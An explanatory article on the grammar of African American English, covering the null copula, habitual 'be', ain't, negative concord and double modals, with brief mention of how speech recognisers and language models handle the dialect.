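# African American English Grammar and Language Technology: Rules, Stigma, Benchmarks and Failures

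## What African American English is, and how linguists tell a rule from an error

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans speak. It shares nearly all of its words and most of its grammar with standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach and most published text uses. The rest consists largely of features, which are grammatical forms or patterns that distinguish one variety from another, such as "she tall" for SAE "she is tall", "he be working" for work that he does regularly, and "Bruce done left" for SAE "Bruce has already left". Schools and courts have long treated such forms as mistakes, and speech recognisers and other language software make extra errors on some of them. Linguists hold that the forms follow rules, as SAE forms do, which is an empirical claim that evidence could have disproved.

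### Speakers and names

The *Survey chapter* in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, was written by Lisa Green, a linguist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. She describes AAE as the native variety of some African Americans and a second variety for others, with its base in the working class. People of all ages speak it, some only within a close circle. Research in the 1960s and 1970s concentrated on adolescent boys in the inner cities, and Green thinks this may be why much of the public takes AAE for street slang. The glossary in Futurum Careers' *Variation and grammar in African American English* (2022), a feature on Green's research, ties the variety to people's contact with networks of African American communities, so ancestry alone does not give someone the grammar.

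AAE varies by region, but its regional forms share a core that makes the single label usable. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) lists Atlanta, Philadelphia, New York, California and the Mississippi Delta among the places where linguists have described AAE. APiCS Online notes that speakers in southwest Louisiana may share patterns with Louisiana Creole, and speakers in Appalachia share some with their neighbours in North Carolina.

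Age and social ties matter as much as place. In *The linguistic consequences of being a lame*, William Labov found that children and adolescents who belonged to street peer groups had the most uniform grammar. "Lames", the boys' word for isolated individuals outside those groups, used the same forms less regularly. Adults commonly move between varieties. In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum gives the example of two people chatting in AAE behind a shop counter who change grammar within a sentence when a white customer walks in.

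The variety has gone by many names. Labov (1969) called it "Negro non-standard English" in *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*. By 1972, in *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence*, he preferred "Black English Vernacular", which he reserved for the consistent dialect of the peer groups. He called that dialect a small part of a range running up to formal literary English. "African American Vernacular English" (AAVE) is the later equivalent. Some linguists have since dropped the V. Language Jones' *What's in a name?* explains that "vernacular" suggests casual talk, whereas the linguist Arthur Spears has argued that AAE has a formal standard register of its own. "African American Language" (AAL) is gaining ground, according to De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*. A Black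 scholar proposed "Ebonics" in 1975, and it reached the public when the school board of Oakland, California, used it in 1996, but Pullum remarks that linguists never adopted it. All these labels refer to AAE or some part of it, though they differ a little in scope, and AAVE is the narrowest in common use.

### A rule and a slip

When a speaker drops a word by mistake, the gap could fall almost anywhere, it adds nothing to the meaning, and the speaker will often go back and correct it. When a rule is at work, speakers of the variety leave the word out in some positions and never in others, and they agree on what the result means. So linguists look for positions where the word cannot be left out. A long list of sentences with a missing "is" proves little, since careless speakers would produce one too, but carelessness would not explain why "is" never goes missing from certain positions.

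Pullum applies the same reasoning to SAE. Some good writers, including Dickens, use "who" in phrases like "a man who everyone seems to think will one day be king", while others, including Shakespeare and Darwin, use "whom". Nobody in either group writes "Whom wants to come and play tennis?" The two groups therefore have slightly different rules for one awkward position, and it would be absurd to say that half of these writers had failed to learn English.

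Evidence about a low-prestige dialect is harder to collect. A linguist studying SAE can ask people whether a sentence sounds right, but Labov thought this method was unreliable for AAE because speakers who live alongside a more prestigious variety tend to judge sentences by that variety's rules when asked. Instead, his team spent years recording six groups of boys and teenagers in South Central Harlem, in interviews and in group sessions. In the group sessions, each boy wore his own microphone, and the conversation moved fast enough to keep the boys from thinking about the recording. Labov compared them with twenty working-class adults from the area and two groups of white boys from upper Manhattan.

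### The null copula

The copula is the verb "be" when it links a subject to a description, as in "she is tall". Studies of AAE usually also count the helping verb in "she is running" as a copula. The null copula is the absence of present-tense "is" or "are" from such sentences. The speakers Labov studied left the verb out before a noun phrase ("she the first one"), an adjective ("he wild"), a place ("you out the game"), the word "not", a verb ending in -ing, and the future form "gon'" or "gonna".

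Several observers had concluded that AAE has no present-tense copula, as Hungarian and Hebrew have none in many sentences and Caribbean creoles have none in some. Labov rejected this because his speakers used the verb in particular places, which they would have had no reason to do if their variety lacked it. They said "was" and "were" in the past, and "I'm" in well over 99% of cases. They used "be" after other verbs ("You got to be good") and in commands ("Be cool, brothers!"), and "is" under emphasis, in tag questions and at the end of a clause ("That's what he is").

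He then noticed that AAE speakers can leave out "is" or "are" in exactly the places where SAE speakers can shorten them to 's or 're.

| Full form | Shortened in SAE | Absent in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| She is tall | She's tall | She tall |
| He is unfortunately here | He's unfortunately here | He unfortunately here |
| What is it for? | What's it for? | What it for? |
| What is it? | impossible: "What's it?" | impossible: "What it?" |
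| That's what she is | impossible: "That's what she's" | impossible: "That's what she" |
| He's as nice as he says he is | impossible: "as he says he's" | impossible: "as he says he" |

Stress explains the match. Speakers shorten "is" by weakening and then dropping its vowel, and English vowels weaken only in unstressed syllables. In "she is tall", the main stress lands on "tall" and leaves "is" weak. In "that's what she is", the phrase that would normally follow the verb is missing from that position, so the verb is stressed and keeps its full vowel. On Labov's account, AAE speakers reduce "she is" to "she's", as SAE speakers do, and may then drop the remaining consonant too. This also explains why some verb forms are not dropped. AAE has processes that remove a final z or r sound but none that removes a final m, so "I'm" keeps its verb. "Was" and "were" remain because they begin with a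 consonant that speakers do not generally drop.

One set of sentences looks like an exception to Labov's principle. He recorded "All I knowed, that I was in the hospital", which omits "was" where it can't be shortened. He noted that white speakers also accept "What I mean, he's crazy", and that the construction occurs only with "do" and verbs of saying, knowing and meaning, so nobody says "All I broke, my leg". He therefore attributed these sentences to a separate process that many kinds of English share. This explanation is reasonable, but it lets him keep a principle he had stated as having no exceptions.

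Later linguists have disputed the mechanism. In a doctoral thesis on copula absence in AAE, Bender concluded, contrary to Labov, that it belongs to sentence structure rather than sound. Both arguments start from the places where the verb cannot be dropped, so both linguists accept that strict limits exist. Pullum sets out the limits as ten conditions and adds some that matter to anyone imitating the dialect: "ain't" never drops, nor does the stressed "BEEN" of "She BEEN married", which means that she married long ago and still is. He also says the verb cannot be dropped at the start of a question, but Labov heard yes-no questions both with and without it.

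Small children follow the main limits on omitting the copula. The reference page *Zero Copula* gives figures from Toya Wyatt's 2001 account of how children acquire AAE. The children omitted the copula less than 1% of the time in the past tense, after "I" and at the end of a clause. They omitted it far more often elsewhere, for example 35% of the time before a location and 18% before a noun. Wyatt took this as a sign that children know the rule as early as age three, though no one teaches it to them and no school grammar of the day contained it.

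### Habitual "be" and perfective "done"

A listener who knows only SAE may hear "he be working" as "he is working" with the wrong form of the verb, but the two mean different things. "He working" describes what he is doing now. "He be working", with a "be" that never changes its form, marks an event that recurs, whether or not it is happening now. APiCS Online glosses "Sue be singing" as "Sue usually sings" and "Sue be at the grocery store" as "Sue is often at the grocery store".

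Janice Jackson, then a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts, tested whether children share this reading. As UMass describes the experiment, she showed them a picture of *Sesame Street*'s Cookie Monster sick in bed without cookies while Elmo stood nearby eating some. Asked who is eating cookies, both AAE and SAE speakers picked Elmo. Asked "Who be eating cookies?", most SAE speakers picked Elmo again, but most AAE speakers picked Cookie Monster, who habitually eats them. Her colleague D'Jaris Coles said of a well-behaved boy who gets into one scuffle that he fights, "but he don't be fighting".

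Habitual "be" follows rules of syntax as well as meaning. According to APiCS Online, "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical in AAE because it describes how churches usually arrange things. "That baptismal pool be behind the choir stands" is ungrammatical because a single pool has a fixed location. Habitual "be" also behaves like an ordinary verb, whereas "is" behaves like an auxiliary. Speakers negate it with "don't", as in "Sue don't be singing". They also use "don't" in tag questions, according to *Multiple Grammars and the Logic of Learnability in Second Language Acquisition*, so they say "He be playing baseball, don't he" rather than "ben't he" or "isn't he". People from outside the dialect sometimes use habitual "be" but fail to form the tag with "do".

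If a form has rules, people can use it incorrectly, and Pullum found an example. In December 1996 the *Washington Post* columnist William Raspberry, himself African American, mocked the Oakland school board with a made-up conversation in AAE. His cab driver asks "What you be talkin' 'bout, my man?" and later explains "I be sayin' hello". Both remarks are about the present moment, so AAE speakers would say "What you talkin' 'bout" and "I'm sayin' hello". Pullum counted four such errors in the sketch. A reader who thinks of AAE as SAE with mistakes cannot explain what Raspberry did wrong.

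Perfective "done" marks an event as complete, with its result in place, so "Bruce done left" means that he has already left. Linguists often spell it "dən" because speakers don't stress it, unlike the "done" of "I have done it". The two can appear together, as in "Sue dən done farm work" ("Sue has done farm work before"). Unlike habitual "be", "dən" comes only before verbs, not before adjectives or expressions of place. It also cannot open a question or take "n't". It can follow habitual "be", as in "Sue be done sung" ("Sue has usually already sung"), but cannot precede it. Labov thought most differences between AAE and SAE lay near the surface, but he singled out habitual "be" and perfective "done" as close to being extra grammatical categories. SAE speakers need adverbs such as "usually" and "already" to express the same meanings.

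### How often, out of how many

A rule may allow a form in certain places without requiring it there. Every speaker in Labov's sample left out "is" some of the time but not always. Speakers mixed full, shortened and absent forms in the same conversation. Labov rejected the usual explanation, that they were switching between two dialects, because the proportions were too orderly. The figures for the Jets, a Harlem group with 29 members in this count, show this regularity.

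| What follows "is" | Chances to use "is" | Full | Shortened | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 373 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Adjective | 209 | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Place | 70 | 21% | 27% | 52% |
| Verb in -ing | 91 | 7% | 19% | 74% |
| "Gonna" | 58 | 3% | 3% | 93% |

The subject also affects how often speakers leave out "is". In individual interviews the Jets left it out 61% of the time after a pronoun and 18% after any other noun phrase. All the Harlem groups left it out more often after pronouns. The white groups never left it out, but they shortened it more often after pronouns. The social setting also made a difference. Adults left out "is" after pronouns 16% of the time in ordinary interview speech and 27% when they relaxed.

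Labov proposed to write such tendencies into the grammar. Let φ be the share of possible cases in which a rule applies, so that φ is 1 for a rule without exceptions. For a variable rule,

φ = 1 − (k₀ − αk₁ − βk₂ − …)

Here k₀ is the general resistance to the rule, which differs with age, class and setting. Each further k is the weight of one condition, such as a pronoun before the verb, and α or β equals +1 where the condition holds and −1 where it does not. Labov used arbitrary weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛ as an illustration, with ½ as k₀. If a preceding pronoun has the weight ¼ and a following -ing verb ⅛, the rule applies 87.5% of the time with both, 62.5% with the pronoun alone, 37.5% with the verb alone and 12.5% with neither. Labov cared less about the exact percentages than about their order, which he expected to recur from speaker to speaker. The order did recur for the strongest conditions,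 but less reliably for weaker ones. For example, the Jets reversed the usual ranking of nouns against adjectives and places when the subject was a full noun phrase.

All of this depends on the column of chances. Absence is least likely before noun phrases, but noun phrases are so common that counting only the absences would make them look like the most favourable site, with about 119 against 54 before "gonna". Labov's principle was that anyone reporting a variable form must give both how often it occurred and how often it could have occurred. Without the second number, he warned, a linguist can prove any preconception by quoting isolated remarks, and will come to notice only the forms most unlike SAE.

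Deciding what counts as a chance for the rule to apply takes judgement. Labov left out positions where "is" never disappears, since including them would make the rule look weaker than it is. He also left out sentences such as "Boot is seventeen", where nobody can hear whether an s belongs to the verb or to the next word. Some researchers count "is" alone and others pool it with "are". Rickford (1991), in *Rappin on the Copula Coffin*, complained that researchers chose a method without defending it, though the choice could affect the results. Researchers who study children's language now routinely code each opportunity. *Marking of Tense and Agreement in Language Samples by Children* codes each suitable context for "is" and "are" as overt or absent, and sets aside "ain't" and habitual "be", which are different forms rather than omissions.

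Researchers can also calculate the rate per sentence or conversational turn, but it then measures something different. De Timmerman and colleagues annotated 500 turns from interviews with AAE speakers and found the null copula in 32 of them, or about 6%, and habitual "be" in 14. The 6% is a good estimate of how often a listener or a piece of software would have met the null copula in those interviews. It does not measure how often speakers chose the form when they had the choice, because many turns had no place for "is" or "are".

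Someone who doesn't use a particular AAE form in a stretch of talk may still be an AAE speaker. In *Variable Use of Features Associated with African American English by Typically-developing Children*, Jackson and Pearson followed the features from age 4 to age 12 and found that mixing marked and unmarked forms was the most common pattern even at 12. Children older than eight who never marked a feature were so rare that Jackson and Pearson suggest always omitting the marking as a possible sign of language delay.

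### Collections of AAE and terms for testing software

Much of the AAE that researchers use to test software comes from two collections. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) is a public set of transcribed interviews, and its 2023 version has about 159.5 hours of speech from 222 main speakers. Mojarad and Tang list its eight parts, from Detroit in 1966 to Valdosta, Georgia, in 2017–2019, with Washington, DC, appearing twice, half a century apart. The speakers were born between 1888 and 2005. The transcribers kept grammar as people spoke it but used standard spelling for pronunciation, so the transcripts show a missing "is" but not a missing final t. People may shift towards SAE with a stranger, so De Timmerman and colleagues used only the 48 interviews in which an African American interviewer knew the speaker well. TwitterAAE, from 2016, is a collection of tweets that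 its builders judged likely to contain AAE, based on users' location and word use. It captures informal writing that interviews miss, but each tweet's inclusion rests on a guess about the writer.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The largest models can answer questions and hold conversations. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of scoring the answers. A parallel pair is two versions of a text in different dialects, with the same meaning and, in a benchmark, the same correct answer. The dialect gap is a system's score on the SAE items minus its score on the matching AAE items, so a model that scored 80% on the SAE items and 74% on the AAE items would have a gap of six percentage points.

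## How ain't and negative concord work

Ain't is a negative helping verb, like "isn't" or "haven't". AAE speakers often use other negative words in the same clause, as in "I ain't never told nobody", which means "I haven't ever told anybody". This pattern, in which several words in a clause mark a single negation, is called negative concord. Both ain't and negative concord follow rules and are older than the United States. Dictionaries and teachers have long discouraged ain't, and negative concord is the feature that most strongly triggers language models' preference for SAE.

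### What ain't stands for

In most varieties of English that have the word, ain't replaces "am not", "is not", "are not", "has not" and "have not". AAE speakers use it for "didn't" as well, so "I ain't step on no dog" means "I didn't step on any dog". It also appears before "got", as in "I ain't even got time for that", where SAE uses "don't have". The form of ain't never changes, so listeners have to work out which verb it replaces from the rest of the sentence, and the next word is usually the best clue.

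| What follows ain't | Example | SAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective, noun or place | She ain't tall | She isn't tall |
| Verb in -ing | She ain't going | She isn't going |
| "Gon" and a verb | She ain't gon go | She isn't going to go |
| Past participle (the form after "have") | She ain't gone | She hasn't gone |
| Bare verb | She ain't go | She didn't go |

With "go", the verb form shows whether "ain't" means "didn't" or "hasn't", because "go" and "gone" sound different. Some other verbs don't make this clear. The past tense and participle of "leave" are both "left", so APiCS Online translates "He ain't left" as both "He hasn't left" and "He didn't leave". AAE speakers often don't pronounce the final t sound of "barked", so the participle sounds like "bark". Sabriya Fisher, in *The Status of ain't in Philadelphia African American English* (2022), quotes a 24-year-old woman talking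 about her dog. "Peanut ain't bark since I had him" means that he hasn't barked, as "since" makes clear. She then describes a night when a man tried to make the dog growl, "and he still ain't bark", which means that he didn't.

Even a clearly bare verb doesn't always show whether ain't means "didn't" or "hasn't". "Andre ain't say nothin' to you?" can have either meaning, according to Fisher's *What's ain't got to do with tense in AAE?* (2016). In her dissertation, *Variation And Change In Past Tense Negation In African American English* (2018), she found that when Philadelphia speakers used ain't for "didn't", they preferred the bare verb and chose the past form, as in "ain't said", only about 25% of the time.

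Other words usually help show which meaning "ain't" has. In Fisher's recordings, "already", "yet" and "never" appeared more often when "ain't" meant "hasn't". In 32 sentences, though, she found no clue to the time in the conversation. In one, a teenage girl recounted telling a police officer "I ain't do nothing". Fisher notes that it may make little difference whether the girl meant "didn't" or "haven't".

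The linguist Charles DeBose proposed that ain't carries no tense and that the kind of verb supplies it, with action verbs giving the "didn't" reading and state verbs the "hasn't" reading. Fisher found a tendency in that direction but also clear exceptions. For example, an 18-year-old describing the day he met a girl said "when I ain't know they was talkin". Know is a state verb, but the phrase can only mean "didn't know". Pitch may be another clue. In a student thesis at Emory University, *An Investigation into the Prosody of Camouflaged Forms in African American English*, the highest pitch on ain't helped predict whether it was past tense, but only for women.

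### Where the word came from

"Ain't" covers so many verbs because several contractions came to be pronounced the same way. "Amn't", for "am not", is recorded from 1618. English speakers tend to avoid the sequence "mn", so they dropped the m and said "an't". "Aren't" appeared in 1675, and speakers who didn't pronounce r before a consonant said that as "an't" too. William Congreve wrote "I an't deaf" in a 1695 play, and a year later John Vanbrugh had a character say of some shoes that they "an't ugly". By the 1710s Jonathan Swift was using "an't" for "is not". Some people pronounced it with a long a, and the spelling "ain't" followed in 1749.

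"Ain't" developed separately from "has not" and "have not". Speakers dropped the s or the v, which gave "han't", a form that appears in William Wycherley's *The Country Wife* (1675). Pronounced with a long a, this became "hain't", and speakers who dropped their h's said "ain't". "Ain't" appears in print for "have not" in 1819.

The use of ain't for "didn't" is much newer. Fisher studied 42 Black Philadelphians born between 1901 and 1969, recorded in casual conversation in the early 1980s. She counted every place where a speaker could have used ain't, the method Labov had insisted on. Speakers used it in 198 of 888 past-tense cases, or 22%. Of the twelve speakers born before 1940, eight never used it this way, and only one reached 11%. She found no significant difference by age in the older uses of ain't.

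| Speaker | Born | Ain't for "didn't" | Ain't in its older uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Valentine | 1901 | 8% | 79% |
| Malika | 1951 | 12.5% | 42.9% |
| Paula | 1964 | 88.2% | 90% |

In Fisher's data, younger speakers used more ain't than their elders only in the past tense, which suggests that the language was changing. If young people were using more stigmatised forms and would give them up later, they would presumably use more ain't in other contexts too. Recordings from different periods also point to change. Speakers in collections that represent early AAE used ain't for "didn't" 2% to 6% of the time, compared with 32% to 50% in Harlem in the 1960s and Cleveland in the 1990s. People raised in Philadelphia also used it more than migrants from the South did, so Fisher places its growth in the northern cities after the Great Migration, the twentieth-century movement of African Americans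 out of the rural South.

No speaker in Fisher's Philadelphia recordings used ain't for "didn't" every time, and many AAE speakers may never use it that way. Black Boston Speaks' *Why ain't he do that?* reports that 33% of Black Bostonians surveyed said they used ain't for "didn't" and 67% said they did not. These percentages are not directly comparable with Fisher's, because they are shares of people and hers are shares of opportunities to use ain't. The survey also relies on self-reports, whereas Fisher worked from recordings.

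Linguists disagree about how "didn't" became one of the forms that ain't replaces. On one account, speakers shortened it as they had shortened the others. They dropped the first d and blended the second into the n, producing something like "int", which sounded enough like ain't to merge with it. Fisher did hear 51 such in-between forms, which she left out of her count. But an initial d should disappear most easily after a consonant, and 93% of her past-tense ain'ts followed a subject pronoun. Nearly all subject pronouns end in a vowel.

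On the other account, ain't first meant "hasn't" and its meaning shifted towards the simple past, as happened with the French and German perfect tenses. Fisher's evidence fits this account better, because speakers favoured ain't over "didn't" before verbs for actions, and the type of verb should not matter if ain't were just a pronunciation of "didn't". She thinks both processes may have contributed. Neither explains why the change happened in AAE and not in the many other varieties that have ain't.

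Linguists often call ain't for "didn't" unique to AAE, which may be true within the United States but is less clear worldwide. The Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), which collects linguists' ratings of how pervasive each feature is in each variety, includes a slightly broader pattern, *157 Ainʼt as generic negator before a main verb*. Linguists have attested this pattern in 16 of 77 varieties and found it absent in 49. Hackert and Laube, in *You ain't got principle, you ain't got nothing*, describe ain't as the all-purpose negator of Bahamian Creole, a language with historical ties to AAE.

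### One negation, several negative words

In negative concord, speakers can mark a single negation more than once in a clause. They mark it on the auxiliary, giving "don't", "can't" or "ain't", and may mark it again on each indefinite word in the same clause, for example by changing "anybody" to "nobody", "anything" to "nothing", "ever" to "never" and "any" to "no". So "I don't never have no problems" means "I don't ever have any problems". Speakers can also mark the subject, and "No game don't last all night" means that no game lasts all night.

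SAE has a similar rule. "I don't have any problems" is grammatical in SAE and "I have any problems" is not, because this use of "any" depends on a negative word. Speakers of both varieties use a special form of the indefinite to show that it falls under the negation. SAE speakers use any-words, while AAE speakers can use no-words or mix the two, as in "didn't none of the children see anything".

Negative concord is limited to one clause. "I didn't ask you not to come" has two clauses, each with its own negation, and both negations count, in AAE as in SAE. The speaker denies having asked someone to stay away. The negations don't cancel out, since a speaker who made no request at all could truthfully say this.

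AAE speakers can sometimes carry concord from one clause into the next. ORAAL, a University of Oregon website about the variety, gives the example "I wasn't sure that nothing wasn't going to come up". If the negatives in the second clause only repeat the negation in the first, the speaker was not sure that anything would come up. According to the site, concord makes the negation clear to the listener by marking it wherever it applies.

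Negative concord does not make a denial stronger, though many people assume it does. Green argues in *Inversion in African American English* that "Nobody didn't want to ride the bus" is no more emphatic than "Nobody wanted to ride the bus". AAE speakers have other ways to add emphasis, such as adding a negative word that has no other function in the sentence. For example, "That girl didn't eat all his beans nothing" is a flat denial that she ate them.

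### "Can't nobody tell you"

Speakers can also put the negative auxiliary first, which linguists call negative inversion, as in "Can't nobody tell you", meaning "Nobody can tell you". The sentence has the word order of a question, but its pitch falls at the end as in a statement. APiCS Online translates "Don't no game last all night" as "Not a single game lasts all night", which is more forceful than its translation of the uninverted version.

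Labov and his colleagues suggested in 1968 that such sentences come about in two ways. In "Can't nobody beat 'em", the speaker moves the auxiliary to the front, as in a question. "Ain't nothin' went down" ("Nothing happened") starts out as "It ain't nothin' went down", with "it" where SAE would have "there", and the speaker leaves out the "it". Sells, Rickford and Wasow (1996), in *An Optimality Theoretic Approach to Variation in Negative Inversion in AAVE*, argued that this account doesn't explain why one pattern should have two sources or why inversion needs a negative. If inversion only added emphasis, positive statements should allow it too, but nobody says "Is somethin' went down" to mean that something happened.

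Their own explanation uses two requirements that can conflict. First, a negative word such as "nobody" must sit below a negative auxiliary in the structure of the sentence. Second, the subject's usual position, before the auxiliary, must be filled. When "nobody" is the subject and fills that position, it is above "can't", which breaks the first requirement. A speaker who gives that requirement priority leaves the position empty and says "Can't nobody beat 'em". In a positive sentence only the second requirement applies, so the subject stays in front. A speaker may also rank the requirements the other way, which allows the uninverted "No game don't last all night".

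Sells and colleagues drew their evidence from recordings, mostly from East Palo Alto, California. They also asked three speakers and five linguists who were native speakers which sentences they could say, a method Labov distrusted for AAE. They checked the answers against the recordings, and the speakers, questioned separately, agreed on many of the crucial cases.

The subject after the auxiliary in negative inversion is almost always a negative indefinite such as "nobody", so "Can't Bruce beat 'em" would be a question. Negative inversion can also occur inside a larger sentence, but there it behaves differently from an inverted question. AAE speakers can't leave "if" out of "Let me know if don't nobody wanna ride the bus", whereas they can't add "if" to the inverted question in "I meant to ask her did she want it".

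Southern white speakers also use negative inversion. eWAVE's *226 "Negative inversion"* records the pattern in 17 of 77 varieties and includes the Appalachian example "but don't nobody live in it". Howe's *Negation and the history of African American English* examined three collections representing early to mid-nineteenth-century AAE and found its negation generally similar to that of nonstandard Southern white English.

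### Do two negatives make a positive?

The grammar of a language determines whether a second negative word adds a second negation or only repeats the first. In negative concord it repeats the first, so "I don't have no money" means that I have no money. The usual objection is that two negations cancel, so the sentence ought to mean that I have money. Two negations do cancel in logic, but the objection wrongly assumes that every negative word adds a negation.

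A teenager in East Palo Alto said "Ain't nobody never told me what to do", which has three negative words. Falling pitch would mark it as a statement in spite of the auxiliary at the front. All three negative words belong to the clause about telling, and "what to do" contains none. "Told" could be a past tense or a participle, but "never" covers the speaker's whole life so far, so "ain't" most likely stands for "hasn't". It carries the negation. "Nobody" and "never" agree with it and have the meanings of "anybody" and "ever". The result is "Nobody has ever told me what to do". In logical notation, with ¬ for "not" and ∃ for "there is", this is

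¬∃x ∃t (x told me what to do at time t)

so there is no person and no time for which the telling happened. Now suppose that each word did add a negation of its own. The sentence would be

¬¬∃x ¬∃t (x told me what to do at time t)

The first two negations cancel, leaving the claim that somebody has never told the teenager what to do. That is true of everyone, since any given person has never met most other people, so it isn't worth saying. The schoolroom rule that three negatives make a negative doesn't help, because this reading is negative but much weaker than what the teenager meant.

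According to *Structural Explanations in Syntactic Variation* (2017), Old and Middle English were predominantly negative concord languages. Many living languages still are, including Russian, where "Marija ne videla nichego", word for word "Maria not saw nothing", means that she saw nothing. Concord is no more illogical in English than in Russian. *On the status of NCIs* tested sentences without the ordinary word for "not" on speakers of Greek, Romanian and Russian. Negative words in the subject or object position, or in both, were still enough to give the whole sentence a single negation. Among varieties of English, eWAVE's *154 Multiple negation / negative concord* records negative concord in 62 of 77, and as pervasive or obligatory in 32. Only 10 definitely lack it, which puts SAE in the minority.

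Concord also seems to be easy to learn. Bintinger's (2019) *Children's Acquisition of Negative Concord and Negative Polarity Items in English* notes reports of children producing it between the ages of two and six although the English around them doesn't have it. Maldonado and Culbertson (2020) found that learners interpreted two negatives as concord more readily than as two separate negations, which they thought surprising for speakers of English. They suggested that processing a negation twice may be hard. Adults who reject concord in their own speech can generally understand it. *Asymmetries in the Acceptability and Felicity of English Negative Dependencies* found that people were more willing to interpret sentences like "the news anchor didn't warn nobody about the floods" as a single negation than to accept them. It raises the possibility that the grammar of SAE speakers can produce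 concord and that they reject it because of its stigma.

Some sentences are still ambiguous. Concord languages can also allow a reading in which the negatives cancel. *Double Negation in a Negative Concord Language* (Déprez, Tubau and colleagues, 2015) found that Catalan speakers preferred the concord reading and reached it faster, but not that they ruled out the other. SAE speakers can stress the second negative, as in "I didn't say NOTHING", to mean that they did say something. The hardest cases have a negative subject and a negative verb. The title of Maldonado and Culbertson (2021), *Nobody Doesn't Like Negative Concord*, plays on this, since it means that everyone likes concord in SAE and that no one does in a concord variety. Green's "Nobody didn't want to ride the bus" has the same form. In AAE it means that nobody wanted to ride, but a listener who applies the SAE rule will think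 that everybody did.

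## How multiple modals and double comparatives work

A modal is a helping verb such as "can", "could", "may", "might", "must", "should", "will" or "would". Speakers use it to say that something is possible, likely, allowed or required. SAE speakers use only one modal in a verb phrase, but AAE speakers can use two or occasionally three, as in "I might could go". Linguists call this a multiple modal, or a double modal if there are two. A double comparative marks a comparison with both "more" and "-er", as in "more happier".

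A double comparative marks one meaning in two places, as negative concord does, whereas each verb in a multiple modal usually has its own meaning. Both forms also occur in other varieties of English. They are rare in natural speech, which makes them hard to study.

### What two modals mean together

Speakers usually begin with an epistemic modal, which expresses how sure they are. This is most often "might" or "may" and sometimes "must". The next modal usually has a root meaning, which concerns what someone is able, willing or obliged to do. Elsman and Dubinsky (2009), in *Double Modal Syntactic Patterns as Single Modal Interactions*, translate "Brian might can visit her" as "It is possible that Brian is able to visit her". To express this, SAE speakers have to say "might be able to", because "can" has no infinitive in SAE. Similarly, "You may should go to the dentist" means that going may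 be a good idea, and "He must wouldn't steal" means that he is surely not inclined to steal.

The table lists some common combinations. MultiMo is a database of almost 2,000 examples of multiple modals from more than forty years of research, mainly in the southern United States, Scotland and northern England. *The semantics, sociolinguistics, and origins of double modals in American English* (Morin and Grieve, 2024) counts MultiMo's American examples and compares them with a very large collection of tweets.

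| Combination | Rough SAE equivalent | Examples in MultiMo | Examples in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| might could | might be able to | 889 | 932 |
| might can | might be able to | 174 | 1,733 |
| might would | perhaps would | 148 | 243 |
| used to could | used to be able to | 101 | 144 |
| may can | may be able to | 78 | 273 |
| might ought to | perhaps ought to | 69 | 32 |
| might should | perhaps should | 50 | 146 |

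"Might can" and "might could" are often interchangeable, though "could" makes a suggestion slightly weaker. People tend to use multiple modals to be indirect. *The Syntax of the Double Modal Construction* (Battistella, 1995) cites a collection of 236 examples from spontaneous conversation in North and South Carolina. The compilers noticed multiple modals mostly in negotiations and other exchanges where someone might lose face. A request such as "Could you might come over here for a minute?" is easier to refuse than the same request without "might".

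Epistemic meanings tend to come before root meanings, but not always. Morin and Grieve judged what each modal meant in 50 random tweets for each of the ten most common combinations. An epistemic meaning came before a root meaning in nearly 60% of the tweets, and a root meaning came before an epistemic one in fewer than 5%. In just over a quarter, both modals were epistemic, as in "that dream might can happen", where both express possibility and the pair comes close to repetition. Both modals were usually epistemic in "might would" too.

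### Where "not" and the question verb go

SAE speakers form a question by moving the modal in front of the subject, so that "You could go" becomes "Could you go?" Many speakers who use "might could" move only "could", which gives "Could you might go?" Some move both modals, as in "Might can you do this later?" They reject "Might you could…?", where "might" moves alone. Speakers also prefer to repeat "could" in a tag question, as in "You might could do that, couldn't you?"

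"Not" can go in more places. Battistella gives "I was afraid you might couldn't find this address", with the negation on "could", and "They might not could have gone over the state line to get her", with "not" after "might". Speakers can also negate both modals. "He might not couldn't refuse" means "He probably couldn't refuse", so the two negatives express a single negation, and Battistella suspects some form of agreement. Other words can also come between the modals, as in "You might still could keep the cuff".

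"Have" follows a similar pattern to the question verb. It can attach to the later modal, as in "We might could've overlooked something", or to both, as in "He mighta should've gotten home by now". Elsman and Dubinsky treat "She mighta could done it", where "have" attaches only to "might", as ungrammatical.

These judgements are less certain than they look in a list of examples. Labov wrote that Southern speakers' intuitions about such questions were very weak. Another linguist's informants gave up when he asked them to turn "he might could do that" into a question. Battistella's college students found "Could you might…?" awkward, but all seemed to have a relative who said it. Most of the examples come from Texas and the Carolinas, and linguists have collected them from white and Black Southerners without always separating the two. It is therefore partly an assumption that AAE speakers follow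 exactly the same rules.

### One word, two modals or something else

In the usual description of English, a clause has only one tensed verb and every modal is tensed, so two modals in one clause should be impossible. Linguists have tried to explain multiple modals by treating the pair as one unit, by arguing that one of the two is not really a modal, and by assigning the two modals different positions in the sentence.

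Marianna Di Paolo proposed in 1989 that speakers store "might could" in their vocabulary as a single item. She found that Texans preferred pairs that matched in tense, such as "might could" (both past in form) and "may can" (both present). When she gave people sentences with "may could" and asked them to correct anything wrong, about 35% of the responses that dealt with the mismatch changed it to a matched pair. Her proposal also fits questions in which both modals move together, but not "Could you might go?" or "might not could", because speakers don't normally split a word in two. Battistella points out that speakers do split some stored phrases, as in "Advantage was taken of Bill". But a phrase that can be split must have internal structure, which a linguist would still have to describe.

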